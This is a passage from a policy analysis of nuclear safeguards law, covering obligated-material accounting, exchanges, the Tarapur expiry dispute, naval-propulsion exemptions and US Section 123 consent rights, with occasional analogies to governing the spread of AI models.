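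Applying the presumption to AI would require a much narrower definition of "same type". Nearly all large language models use the same basic design, the transformer, so under a test based on process, almost every language model trained in a receiving country would be presumed to derive from the supplier's. Technical tests of whether one model derives from another might narrow the group, but a conclusive presumption is meant to avoid relying on such tests. The twenty-year period would also be very long for a field where developers replace their leading models within months.

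### From tracing copies to preventing them

The suppliers eventually adopted the policy that the Soviet Union had wanted. For agreements made after 3 April 1992, they require a non-nuclear-weapon state to have safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use before they supply listed items, with rare exceptions for safety. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (2000) contains this condition and the older rule on plants of the same type. It also defines technology more widely, to include instruction, skills, training and working knowledge, but not basic scientific research or information in the public domain.

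The older rule became largely redundant once buyers had comprehensive safeguards. Brazil went through the same change. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996 and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, had been under full IAEA safeguards for several years by 1998. A protocol suspended safeguards under the agreement with West Germany in October 1998, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976*.

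The rule on copied plants is absent from the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (2006). The covering note's list of changes from the previous version does not include its removal, so the suppliers must have removed it earlier, after March 2000. The phrase "same type" still appears in a provision on exports, which requires a buyer to get the supplier's consent before transferring enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plants or equipment "of the same type derived from items originally transferred". Being of the same type is not enough to require consent under this provision, because the exported plant must also be *derived* from the original, and the guidelines no longer presume that it is.

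The suppliers have since tried to prevent copying. Under the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), a supplier of established enrichment technology should avoid, as far as practicable, transferring the knowledge needed to design and manufacture the equipment. It should also seek terms that "do not permit or enable replication" of the plant. The buyer still gets the information it needs for regulation, safe installation and operation, so in effect it can run the plant without learning how to build another. The guidelines still cover later plants in one respect, because suppliers should seek a binding promise that no plant based on the technology will enrich uranium above 20 per cent.

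AI companies already sell access to models in much the same way, keeping the weights on their own computers. The arrangement protects models less well than centrifuges, because enriched uranium reveals little about the centrifuge that made it, while a model's answers are enough to distill it.

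## Mixed origins: whose conditions apply when sources are combined

A state with an item-specific agreement can load an unlisted reactor with both safeguarded fuel bought abroad and fuel made from its own uranium. Neutrons from each fuel then make plutonium in the other, and nobody can tell afterwards which neutron made which plutonium nucleus. Read strictly, the rule on material formed "in or by the use of" safeguarded material might cover nearly all the plutonium, even if the safeguarded fuel were a small part of the load.

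### The 0.3 threshold

Paragraph 23 of the IAEA's INFCIRC/66 deals with this by counting fissionable isotopes, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239:

ratio = fissionable isotopes in safeguarded material ÷ all fissionable isotopes in the reactor

If the ratio is below 0.3, safeguards cover only that fraction of the plutonium produced, and the rest is exempt. At 0.3 or above, safeguards cover all of it.

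Suppose the fuel in a reactor contains 100 kilograms of fissionable isotopes and the reactor makes 10 kilograms of plutonium before the next fuel change. If 20 of the 100 kilograms are in safeguarded fuel, the ratio is 0.2 and safeguards cover 2 kilograms of the plutonium. If 35 kilograms are in safeguarded fuel, the ratio is 0.35 and safeguards cover all 10.

The amount of plutonium under safeguards jumps at the threshold. With 29 kilograms of uranium-235 in safeguarded fuel, 2.9 kilograms of plutonium are covered, and with 30, all 10 are. One more kilogram of purchased uranium-235 therefore brings another 7.1 kilograms of plutonium under safeguards, nearly a significant quantity. An operator who wants to keep plutonium uninspected has a reason to stay just below 0.3. INFCIRC/66 does not explain the figure, which may be a compromise between ignoring small contributions of foreign fuel and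 letting a heavy user of such fuel keep most of the output uninspected.

Under the rule, the ratio changes only when the operator changes the fuel, although the real proportions shift as the fuel burns. The exemption does not apply in a safeguarded reactor, whatever the fuel mixture.

Under this rule, the safeguarded share can shrink or grow from one generation of plutonium to the next. Suppose the state separates the plutonium in the first case and puts the 2 safeguarded kilograms into another unlisted reactor, along with domestic fuel containing 18 kilograms of fissionable isotopes. If all the plutonium counts as fissionable, the ratio is 0.1, and safeguards cover a tenth of the new plutonium. If the domestic fuel contains only 4 kilograms, the ratio is one-third, and safeguards cover everything the reactor makes.

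### Obligated material

Comprehensive safeguards make this calculation unnecessary in most countries, but supplier governments still need to know which material their conditions apply to. Obligated material is nuclear material that the accounts record as subject to a supplier's conditions. The World Nuclear Association's *Swaps in the International Nuclear Fuel Market* (2015) compares these obligations to flags on the material. The IAEA does not enforce the obligations.

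Australia's safeguards office, ASNO, describes one such system in its 2023–24 annual report. Australia had 25 cooperation agreements in force, covering 43 countries and Taiwan. Australian-obligated material may not be used for any military purpose, including naval propulsion and depleted uranium munitions. The obligation follows the uranium through each stage of processing and extends to material generated from it. Although Australia exports uranium and not plutonium, its accounts at the end of 2004 included 86 tonnes of plutonium in irradiated fuel, according to the parliamentary committee report *Australia's uranium*.

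Australia is also subject to such conditions. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists 186 used fuel assemblies from an Australian research reactor that were going to France for reprocessing. They contained about 425 kilograms of American-obligated uranium and 4 kilograms of American-obligated plutonium that had formed in Australia.

### Equivalence and proportionality

A Japanese utility that buys Australian uranium might have it converted into a gas in Canada, enriched in France, made into fuel in Japan and reprocessed in the United Kingdom. The plants along the way mix uranium from many mines, and atoms of the same isotope are identical, so no one can pick out the Australian ones afterwards. Governments and companies therefore track quantities, using two principles that ASNO defines:

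- **Equivalence:** when obligated material loses its separate identity, for example through mixing, an equivalent quantity of the mixture takes on the obligation. Lower-quality material cannot serve as the equivalent.
- **Proportionality:** when a plant processes or irradiates obligated material together with other material, the obligation applies to a corresponding proportion of the output.

The World Nuclear Association explains that equivalence for uranium depends on the number of fissile atoms, which slow neutrons can split. For plutonium, it depends on weight, with all isotopes counted equally. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* reproduces an official comparison with a bank, whose depositors expect the right amount of money back but not the same notes and coins.

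Suppose an enrichment plant receives 60 tonnes of Australian-obligated natural uranium and 40 tonnes of Canadian-obligated natural uranium. It enriches the mixture from 0.711 per cent uranium-235 to 4 per cent, leaving depleted uranium at 0.25 per cent. Since the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the amount of product follows from the percentages:

enriched uranium = 100 × (0.711 − 0.25) ÷ (4 − 0.25) ≈ 12.3 tonnes

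The accounts then divide each output 60 to 40. The last row assumes that a reactor burns all the enriched uranium and makes plutonium at the upper rate for a typical large reactor, 290 kilograms per 25 tonnes of fuel.

| | Australian-obligated | Canadian-obligated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium delivered | 60 t | 40 t | 100 t |
| Enriched uranium | 7.4 t | 4.9 t | 12.3 t |
| Depleted uranium | 52.6 t | 35.1 t | 87.7 t |
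| Plutonium in used fuel | 86 kg | 57 kg | 143 kg |

Any cylinder of enriched uranium leaving the plant may contain atoms from both countries, even if it is labelled with only one. Each supplier can still count on its conditions applying to the right amount of material. Proportionality has no threshold like the one in paragraph 23, so suppliers of 10 and 35 per cent of the uranium would have claims on 10 and 35 per cent of the plutonium, respectively.

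### Several flags on the same uranium

When uranium from several suppliers goes into the same plant, each supplier's conditions apply to a share of the output. But when several countries handle the same uranium in turn, each may attach conditions to all of it. *Nuclear Material* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, gives an example. Uranium mined in Australia, converted with Canadian technology, enriched with European technology and made into fuel with Japanese technology could reach the United States with four sets of obligations. The European obligations would be to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which handles nuclear accounting for the EU.

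Whether processing adds an obligation depends on the country. According to the World Nuclear Association, the United States attaches an obligation to foreign material that American plants convert, enrich or fabricate, while Canada does not attach one to foreign uranium that it only converts for a customer and re-exports. Combinations of obligations are common enough that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives some of them their own codes, such as Australia/Euratom and Canada/Russia.

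A holder of uranium that carries obligations to several governments must satisfy all of them. Even a simple split can cause practical trouble, because the plutonium in a fuel assembly can be divided 60 to 40 between two sets of obligations in the accounts, but a reprocessing plant dissolves the whole assembly. Reprocessors therefore ask for fuel with only one set of obligations, and some utilities avoid obligated uranium as far as they can.

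### Exchanging obligations

Companies can consolidate the obligations on their uranium by exchanging them between batches, without moving any of the uranium. In an example from the Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges*, a reactor operator has several fuel elements that are each partly Australian-obligated. The operator can assign the whole Australian quantity to one element and keep simpler records for the others. INFCIRC/66 also lets a state end safeguards on one batch by substituting another for it.

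Exchanges can also make shipping unnecessary. *Australia's uranium* describes a case in which an American utility has 100 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium in France, and a German utility has 100 tonnes of South African uranium in the United States. They could sell each other the uranium and ship both lots across the Atlantic, or they could use a book transfer, which leaves both lots in place and swaps their labels.

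Australia allows exchanges of obligations within a partner's territory without prior consent if the quantities are equivalent, there is an operational reason, and the quality of the material under Australian conditions does not fall. For example, an operator cannot move an Australian obligation from enriched to natural uranium. The EU counts as one territory for this purpose. According to the World Nuclear Association, Euratom approves each exchange between accounting areas itself. It requires an economic or industrial justification, and the exchange must not reduce the amount of material under the most restrictive conditions. Exchanges between jurisdictions need the consent of the suppliers and of the authorities at both locations, and they are very rare.

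In the United States, companies and government laboratories report to a central database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, which began accounting for obligations in October 2003. According to Department of Energy training slides (2013), an earlier method had no suitable codes for some obligations, including those arising from the equipment used to process the material. Under the new system, the government notified each facility of its opening balance. When two facilities exchange obligations, both file the same transaction form, and the software checks that their entries agree.

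GAO counted 817 exchanges between American facilities from October 2003 to November 2015. Commercial facilities made 802 of them, mostly to give customers uranium with the obligations they wanted and to avoid transport. About 99 per cent swapped obligated for unobligated material, and 92 per cent involved Australian or Canadian obligations. Only two involved plutonium. The count omits exchanges between customer accounts within one facility, which one company said were frequent.

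GAO found the records generally accurate, but 17 of the 169 facilities with obligated material had a negative balance at some point, having passed on more obligations than they had material to cover. Most cases arose because reporting was briefly delayed or a plant delivered uranium with a particular flag before its own supply had arrived. One facility assigned too many obligations to its shipments and had a negative balance for 18 months, through three reconciliations of its accounts, until it obtained the missing obligations in an exchange.

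### Book entries and atoms

Critics of Australian uranium exports object that the conditions apply only to ledger entries, so the actual uranium can go anywhere. Richard Broinowski, who wrote a book on Australia's nuclear history, told the parliamentary inquiry behind *Australia's uranium* that exported uranium is as hard to trace as sugar or wheat. The Victorian branch of the Medical Association for Prevention of War called the accounting "virtual".

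ASNO accepted that nobody can trace individual atoms of Australian uranium. Its director general, John Carlson, said that Australia could control them only by running the entire fuel cycle at home and leasing fuel to other countries, as the Soviet Union once did. He conceded that Australian atoms could in theory have entered weapons through plants that processed civil and military uranium together, but said that most nuclear-weapon states used separate plants or cleaned the equipment between civil and military runs. ASNO added that mixing does not benefit a weapons programme, because the amount and quality of its unobligated uranium stay the same.

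That answer holds for the total. In the enrichment example, 60 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium go in, and the accounts still show 60 tonnes of Australian-obligated material coming out. An exchange also leaves the amount of obligated material unchanged, but it changes which uranium the conditions apply to, and in some cases that matters.

In 1988 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that Euratom and the German company Nukem had used exchanges to evade Australian controls, including the requirement for Australia's consent to enrichment above 20 per cent. The Australian minister responsible, John Kerin, replied that the highly enriched uranium was under American conditions after an exchange, and that an equivalent amount of other material had remained under Australian conditions. If he was right, nobody broke the agreement, but the exchange removed the need for Australia's consent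 to the enrichment. The parliamentary committee that reviewed the affair wanted much more evidence before concluding that equivalence was a loophole through which material could reach military programmes.

The United States has openly used exchanges for a military purpose. A Tennessee Valley Authority power reactor produces tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that US nuclear weapons need in regular supply. The Department of Energy allows only unobligated uranium in that reactor's fuel. In 2014 and 2015, three fuel companies each carried out an exchange to preserve unobligated uranium for tritium production, according to GAO. After such an exchange, uranium that arrived under a promise of peaceful use can fuel the tritium reactor, as long as the promise now covers an equal amount of other uranium. The suppliers might not notice, because the annual US reports give national totals and most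 do not mention exchanges.

Shipping the uranium could have achieved the same result, so the exchange is not the main problem. The stronger criticism is that using foreign uranium in power stations leaves more unobligated uranium for weapons. ASNO replied to a similar argument about China that uranium is plentiful, and that a weapon takes as little as 5 tonnes of natural uranium while a large reactor needs about 200 tonnes a year. This is convincing for natural uranium but less so for the American case, where the scarce material is *enriched* uranium without foreign conditions. The United States lost its only supplier of that material in 2013, and the Department of Energy expected its stock to run out between 2038 and 2041.

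### A quantity that adds up

Equivalence and proportionality work because accountants can measure the material they are dividing and predict how each process will change it. In the enrichment example, the 100 tonnes of natural uranium contain 711 kilograms of uranium-235. About 492 kilograms end up in the enriched uranium and 219 in the depleted uranium, which together equal the amount the suppliers delivered. If the totals did not match, some material would have been lost, mismeasured or diverted.

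A reactor destroys some of the uranium and creates plutonium, but engineers can calculate both amounts from the type of reactor and the energy the fuel has produced. ASNO compares its partners' reports with the amount of plutonium it expects their reactors to make. No one can measure the plutonium in used fuel precisely until a plant reprocesses the fuel. Until then the accounts rely on an estimate, but of a definite amount that can eventually be checked. A merger of two AI models has no comparable amount to estimate, because a model that supplies 20 per cent of the averaged weights may contribute nearly all of a particular ability or none of it.

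## When safeguards end: what "in perpetuity" means

A fuel contract usually runs for a few decades, but the plutonium made from the fuel lasts far longer. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years. If the 290 kilograms in a large reactor's yearly used fuel were all plutonium-239, it would take about 125,000 years to decay to 8 kilograms, one significant quantity. By then, most of it would have turned into uranium-235, which can also be used in a bomb. An agreement that expires after thirty years therefore leaves open who may do what with the material afterward.

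The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* summarises the US requirement as safeguards "in perpetuity". More precisely, Section 123a(1) of the Act requires the buyer to guarantee safeguards on the supplied material and equipment, and on weapon-usable material produced with them, "so long as the material or equipment remains under the jurisdiction or control" of the buyer. The guarantee holds even if the rest of the agreement has expired or one side has suspended or terminated it.

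"In perpetuity" here means that the duty has no end date and outlives the agreement that created it. The duty does end when the buyer no longer holds the material. But the buyer cannot end it alone by shipping the material abroad, because the same section of the law requires American consent for such transfers. IAEA rules also end safeguards on material once it can no longer be used for any nuclear purpose.

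### From fixed terms to the life of the material

The agency's first safeguards rules, from 1961 and reprinted in *Safeguards Related Articles from the Statute of International Atomic Energy Agency*, were much less durable. When states asked the agency to take over safeguards on their dealings, the agreement had to be for "a specified period", and the rules covered only the first generation of produced material. INFCIRC/66 removed the limit on generations, but under its paragraph 26(f), safeguards still end when the conditions in the agreement no longer apply, "by expiration of the agreement or otherwise".

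The IAEA board dealt with this in 1973, on the basis of a paper numbered GOV/1621. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) gives an account of what the board decided for new item-specific agreements:

- An agreement should last for as long as the state actually uses the supplied items.
- The clause on termination should keep the parties' rights and duties alive for supplied nuclear material, and for material produced with any supplied item, until the agency has ended safeguards on it under paragraph 26 or 27.

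Safeguards on plutonium can therefore outlast the reactor that produced it. If a state buys a reactor in 1975 and dismantles it in 2005, the reactor no longer keeps the agreement in force, but the plutonium it made stays under safeguards wherever it is now held.

The wording looks circular, because paragraph 26 lists expiry as one way safeguards end. If expiry still worked as before, the 1973 decision would have changed nothing. The decision makes sense only if the new clause keeps the conditions in force after the agreement has ended, in which case paragraph 26(f) has no effect.

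The decision applied only to new agreements. The same problem arose in American law when Congress added the present Section 123 guarantees in 1978. The U.S. Code's *Renegotiation of agreements for cooperation* required the president to immediately begin seeking these guarantees from existing partners. But the U.S. Code's *Authority to continue agreements for cooperation* (2018) preserves a provision of the same act that let cooperation continue under the older agreements, so a partner that refused to renegotiate kept its old terms.

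Comprehensive agreements are in one respect less durable than item-specific ones made after 1973:

| Agreement | How long it lasts | Material after it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Item-specific, before the 1973 decision | As the parties agreed | Free on expiry, unless the agreement provides otherwise |
| Item-specific, following the 1973 decision | While the state uses the supplied items | Safeguards continue until the agency ends them |
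| Comprehensive, under the NPT | While the state belongs to the NPT | No general rule that safeguards continue |
| Comprehensive, Albania (1988) | A fixed term, with possible extensions | Safeguards continue on everything covered |

A state may leave the NPT on three months' notice, and its comprehensive agreement then ends too. Any older item-specific agreement that the comprehensive one had suspended should resume, but it covers only the items it listed and what those items produced. This is one reason for suppliers to seek a promise that does not depend on the treaty, as Section 123a(1) requires. Albania's agreement, made before it joined the NPT, shows that a comprehensive agreement can include its own survival clause.

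### The ways out

Apart from expiry, most of the ways out of safeguards depend on what has happened to the material or where it has gone. Paragraphs 26 and 27 of INFCIRC/66 and paragraphs 11 to 14 of INFCIRC/153 compare as follows:

| Reason | INFCIRC/66 | INFCIRC/153 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the supplier | 26(a), with conditions | Treated as a transfer abroad |
| Removal from a safeguarded plant | 26(b), with conditions | None |
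| Consumption, dilution or practical irrecoverability | 26(c) | 11 |
| Substitution of other material | 26(d) | None |
| Transfer to another country | 26(e) | 12 |
| Non-nuclear use | 27 | 13 |
| Non-explosive military use | None | 14, for as long as the use lasts |

Returning material to the supplier ends safeguards on it only if the material meets an IAEA condition aimed at plutonium. It must not have been "improved" under safeguards, or else any plutonium formed in it must already have been separated or released. Used fuel doesn't meet the first requirement because it contains plutonium that was not there on delivery. Unlike returning fresh fuel, returning used fuel therefore doesn't by itself end safeguards on the plutonium inside.

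Paragraph 26(b) works similarly for a state's own uranium that came under safeguards only because it passed through a safeguarded plant. Once the uranium has left the plant and the state has separated out the plutonium, safeguards on the uranium can end, but the plutonium stays covered.

The physical test in paragraph 26(c), which paragraph 11 of the IAEA's INFCIRC/153 shares, requires the agency to determine that the material has been consumed, is too dilute for any relevant nuclear use, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". Uranium-235 that has split in a reactor clearly meets this test, and traces of plutonium in reprocessing waste may meet it once the operator has melted the waste into glass. An IAEA advisory group concluded in 1988 that used fuel does not qualify even after burial in a deep repository, because a later government could dig it up. Since the test depends on the cost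 and effort of recovery, better technology could in principle make a past decision look wrong. Partly for this reason, states with an additional protocol must still report the location and any further processing of certain wastes released from safeguards, according to the IAEA glossary. Model weights do not decay or get used up, so an AI rule could not adopt this test unchanged.

**Substitution** releases one batch of material from safeguards in exchange for another. The replacement must be the same element, contain at least as much of the fissionable isotopes by weight, and have a similar or higher proportion of them. For example, a state that wants to free 10 kilograms of plutonium containing 70 per cent of those isotopes, or 7 kilograms, could offer 8.75 kilograms at 80 per cent. It could not offer 14 kilograms at 50 per cent, even though that also contains 7 kilograms, because the proportion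 is too low. The agency must agree to each exchange, and it may also accept plutonium in place of the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less. Comprehensive agreements do not provide for substitution, because all of the state's peaceful material is already under safeguards and it has none outside to offer.

INFCIRC/66 also allows a kind of deposit. Safeguards on plutonium in used fuel may lapse for up to six months during reprocessing if the state puts up uranium enriched to at least 90 per cent, with a uranium-235 content equal to the weight of the plutonium. For 20 kilograms of plutonium, the deposit would be about 22 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. When reprocessing finishes or the six months run out, whichever comes first, safeguards return to the plutonium and the state gets its uranium back.

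Transfers abroad mostly replace one set of inspections with another. Under INFCIRC/66, the agency must normally be satisfied, before safeguarded material leaves, that its own safeguards or broadly consistent ones will apply at the destination. If the material leaves under another party's safeguards and later returns, the agency's safeguards resume. Under a comprehensive agreement, the exporting state's responsibility ends once the importing state has taken it on.

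Uranium's non-nuclear uses include dense alloys and coloured ceramic glazes. The state and the agency must agree on the terms for ending safeguards on uranium used in these ways. Under a comprehensive agreement, safeguards end only if the uranium is practicably irrecoverable. If it is still recoverable, the state can ask for an exemption instead, but it must reverse the exemption before storing or processing that uranium together with safeguarded material.

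### Tarapur

The best-known dispute over expiry concerned two American reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. The 1963 cooperation agreement between India and the United States ran for thirty years from October of that year. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) contains its text and the safeguards agreement that both governments made with the agency.

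The United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to a net 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. In return, the station could run only on American material and material derived from it, including any plutonium recovered from the station's used fuel. The first deliveries contained almost 83 tonnes of uranium. Even at half the plutonium yield of a typical modern reactor, that uranium would have produced about 480 kilograms of plutonium, or 60 significant quantities.

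India could reprocess the fuel in its own plants only after both governments made a "joint determination" that safeguards could work effectively there. Until then, India could not alter the fuel's form or content. The United States also had the first option to buy any plutonium that India's peaceful programme did not need.

After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress made comprehensive safeguards a condition of further American supply. India refused to accept them, and France took over the fuel deliveries in the early 1980s. The United States neither removed the used fuel nor agreed to let India reprocess it, and the storage pools filled.

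India's view was that its duties would end with the agreement. Some years in advance, *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, projected that the last uranium then being enriched for Tarapur would leave the reactors by 1992 and cool until about 1993. In India's view, it could then legally use the plutonium from that fuel in bombs. As the date approached, Business India (1993) argued that the country had a strong legal case for reprocessing. Indian officials added that Washington had broken its promise to supply fuel and could hardly insist on the conditions attached to it.

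The American government held that India's duties on the fuel, including the need for American consent to reprocess it, outlasted the 1963 agreement. The promise to sell fuel applied "during the period of this Agreement", whereas the clause on reprocessing contained no such words, which could suggest that only the promise to sell was temporary. But India's promise to the agency not to use the material for military purposes applied only "while subject to this Agreement", and the agreement containing that promise was to last only as long as the 1963 one. This later agreement dated from January 1971, two years before the board's decision on duration, and had no clause to continue safeguards after it ended.

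India had the stronger case on the narrower question of IAEA inspection, because the agency's agreement expressly tied its duration to that of the 1963 agreement. The American claim to a continuing say over reprocessing was more arguable, but a duty meant to last as long as the plutonium exists should not depend on what a reader infers from a missing phrase.

India agreed to new safeguards, so nobody had to settle the point. India and the agency exchanged letters on 1 October 1993, before the old agreement expired, and again on 1 December. They then made a longer-term arrangement, the IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994), which covered all the nuclear material under the earlier agreements. The board approved it on 21 February 1994 and it took effect on 1 March (IAEA 1994). The United States was not a party. The same fuel remained under inspection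 because India had made a new commitment.

India probably had a practical motive. France had joined the NPT in 1992 and, as Business India reported, would not renew its contract after October 1993 unless India accepted safeguards on all its plants, so the station needed another source of fuel. According to the India Environment Portal's *US lifts embargo*, the agency cleared a plan to burn Indian-made fuel containing plutonium, which one analyst in New Delhi took as a sign that Washington had softened. Letters published by the IAEA (1994) show that in August 1994 India also asked to bring fuel from a new foreign supplier under the agreement, because that supplier required safeguards. India would have found it harder to persuade such a supplier if it had just let safeguards lapse on its old fuel.

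The dispute affected later bargaining. In March 2006, India agreed to safeguards on each of its civil plants for the plant's lifetime, on condition that the plant had an assured fuel supply in perpetuity. *The Heart of the Matter*, published in Outlook India, connects this demand to India's "bitter memories" of Tarapur. India's later safeguards agreement with the IAEA mentions "corrective measures" India may take if foreign fuel stops, but does not define them. Critics feared that they could mean withdrawing reactors from inspection.

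The next American cooperation agreement with India, in force since December 2008, was more explicit. Its main controls, including those on peaceful use and reprocessing, continue after expiry while the material remains under the holder's control. The two governments agreed on terms for reprocessing in March 2010. Harvey explains in *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications* that both the plants and the material must be under IAEA safeguards. According to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), the old Tarapur fuel also could not be reprocessed until a new plant was built for the purpose. Seventeen years after the 1963 agreement expired, India had accepted by treaty the kind of American say over that fuel that it had earlier said would lapse.

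### Leaving for a submarine

Item-specific agreements ban military use, which keeps safeguarded fuel out of warships. In February 1975 the agency's director general told the board that the ban also covered nuclear explosives of any kind. Many later agreements expressly ban them, so a state cannot avoid the ban by calling an explosion peaceful. Comprehensive agreements are less strict, and paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 sets the terms on which a state may withdraw material from safeguards for submarine propulsion.

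The state must first tell the agency that it will not use the material in explosives, and that the planned use does not break any peaceful-use promise covered by agency safeguards. A supplier can therefore prevent the state from removing material from safeguards this way by requiring that it stay in peaceful use. Section 123a(3) bars any military purpose for material supplied under an ordinary American agreement, and Australia's conditions on its uranium do the same.

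The state and the agency then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, but the agency does not approve the military activity or receive secret information about it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use, so paragraph 14 interrupts them rather than ending them. The interruption can still be long, because a submarine reactor can run for about thirty years on one load of fuel.

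As of 1989, the agency had never made such an arrangement. Two countries have since asked for one. Brazil is building a submarine reactor to run on low enriched uranium from its own plants, and sent the agency a first proposal in 2022. Its safeguards agreement, shared with Argentina, replaces paragraph 14 with "special procedures" for propulsion. Australia began talks in 2023, after agreeing to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with help from the United States and the United Kingdom under the AUKUS partnership. The governing agreement among the three took effect in January 2025. Both Brazil and Australia were still in talks with the agency that year.

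China has led the opposition to the Australian plan. It argues that nuclear-weapon states would be handing tonnes of weapon-grade uranium to a state that has promised not to acquire weapons, and that the drafters of paragraph 14 did not have such a transfer in mind. It wants all the agency's members to settle the question together. The AUKUS governments reply that paragraph 14 contains no exception for imported fuel, and that its terms leave the arrangement to the state and the agency. They also point out that the reactors will arrive as sealed units that need no refuelling. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the programme, and it could not make a bomb from the fuel without chemical processing, for which it has no plant.

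The legal reply is fairly strong, because paragraph 14 applies based on how a state uses the material, not where it came from. But the practical assurances apply only to Australia. Another state could cite the same paragraph while enriching its own uranium and making its own fuel, and would then have both the material and the means to process it. Brazil's case raises this problem more directly, although its low enriched fuel would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon.

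Much then depends on when the suspension begins. Paragraph 14 suspends safeguards "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity". On a narrow reading, this covers only fuel inside a submarine, so inspectors could follow the uranium through enrichment, fuel fabrication and storage until it is loaded. A broader reading would count a naval fuel factory as part of the military activity and remove the uranium from inspection while it is still in a form that a state could easily divert. Navies have a reason to favour the broader reading because they want to protect the design of their fuel.

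Resuming safeguards after the interruption is similarly difficult. When a submarine retires and its used fuel goes into civil storage, inspectors must account for uranium they may not have seen for three decades. They can compare it with the quantity declared at the start, but to know how much should be left, they also need to know how heavily the reactor was used, which navies usually keep secret.

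## Consent rights: what the supplier may still decide after the sale

At Tarapur, India and the United States disagreed about whether IAEA inspection would continue and whether India needed American permission to reprocess the fuel. American law requires ordinary civil nuclear trade agreements to include such consent rights. Since the 1980s, however, the United States has given some partners its consent decades in advance, and critics argue that this gives up control that Congress had told the government to keep.

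### Nine conditions

Section 123a of the US Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code, lists nine conditions for a cooperation agreement:

1. Safeguards last as long as the buyer holds the supplied items or material made with them.
2. A non-nuclear-weapon state accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material.
3. The buyer does not use the supplies, or material made with them, for explosives or any other military purpose.
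4. The United States may demand the supplies back if the buyer tests a nuclear explosive or ends a safeguards agreement.
5. The buyer does not retransfer the supplies without American consent.
6. The buyer keeps the material physically secure.
7. The buyer does not reprocess or enrich the material, or alter it in certain other ways, without prior American approval.
8. The buyer stores plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 20 per cent only in places that the United States has approved in advance.
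9. The same conditions apply to plants that the buyer builds with sensitive American technology.

Conditions 2 and 4 do not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states. According to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress (Kerr and Nikitin 2025), no agreement in force relies on the president's power to waive a condition, although Congress passed a special law to exempt India from some of the conditions. Congress has 90 days to review an ordinary agreement, which can then take effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against it.

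### Retransfer, reprocessing and return

Under Condition 5, the buyer needs American consent to pass the material to "unauthorized persons" or let it leave the buyer's jurisdiction. In practice the second restriction matters more. Under the agreement with Japan, the Japanese government decides who is authorised at home, so American consent is needed only when material leaves the country. Euratom counts as a single party, so a shipment from Germany to France is not a retransfer.

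Condition 7 requires the holder to get approval for any reprocessing or enrichment of the material. Other changes "in form or content" need approval only for plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched above 20 per cent and irradiated material. A factory can therefore press low enriched uranium into fuel pellets without approval, but needs it to make pellets from plutonium or to dissolve a used fuel rod for analysis.

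Condition 4, the right to demand return, covers supplied material and equipment and the weapon-usable material made with them. Under the statute, either a nuclear test or the ending of an IAEA safeguards agreement triggers this right. The 1987 cooperation agreement with Japan adds other triggers, including a material violation of a safeguards agreement. It also requires the country demanding the return to consult first and pay fair market value. The Euratom agreement requires that country to pay for removal as well.

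A government that has just tested a bomb may well refuse to hand over its plutonium, and the statute provides no means of collecting it. The right to demand its return still gives the United States a legal claim and a reason to treat the material as wrongly held. That right would be weaker still for AI, because a state that returned a model's weights, unlike one that returned a fuel rod, could have kept a copy. An AI agreement would need a right to demand deletion instead, and inspectors would find it very hard to confirm that a state had deleted every copy.

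### "Used in" and "produced through the use of"

Return, retransfer and reprocessing rights do not cover quite the same material. If a country runs an American reactor on Canadian uranium, condition 7 applies to everything "used in or produced through the use of" the reactor, which includes the Canadian uranium. Conditions 4 and 5 omit the words "used in", so they cover only what the reactor produces:

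| American right | Canadian uranium | Plutonium formed in it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand return (4) | No | Yes |
| Refuse retransfer (5) | No | Yes |
| Refuse reprocessing or enrichment (7) | Yes | Yes |

The difference hardly matters while the fuel is intact, because nobody can ship the uranium in a used fuel rod without the plutonium. After reprocessing, the operator could export the recovered uranium without American consent, though Canada might have its own conditions.

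Section 123a also leaves unclear whether it covers later generations of material. It applies to the products of material transferred under the agreement, whereas INFCIRC/66 applies to the products of any safeguarded material and so passes safeguards on without limit. Plutonium made from American uranium clearly qualifies under Section 123a. If a domestic reactor then burns that plutonium and makes more, the new plutonium comes from material that the United States never transferred. A broad reading would still cover it, because it could not have been made without the American uranium.

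The agreement with Japan does settle it. Where plutonium forms in a reactor that the United States did not supply, minutes attached to the agreement apply the consent rights to a share of it, "and similarly for subsequent generations":

American share = transferred nuclear material used ÷ all nuclear material used

Attributing new plutonium to suppliers by the weight of their material works well for ordinary fuel and badly for fuel made with recycled plutonium. A tonne of mixed fuel might contain 50 kilograms of plutonium subject to American conditions and 950 kilograms of depleted uranium that is not. By weight, the American share of the new plutonium is 5 per cent. Counting only fissionable isotopes, as in paragraph 23 of INFCIRC/66, would put the share at about 95 per cent if those isotopes make up 70 per cent of the plutonium and 0.2 per cent of the uranium. The two governments seem to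 have recognised the problem, because they promised to look for formulas that would reflect the "relative contributions" of weapon-usable and other material.

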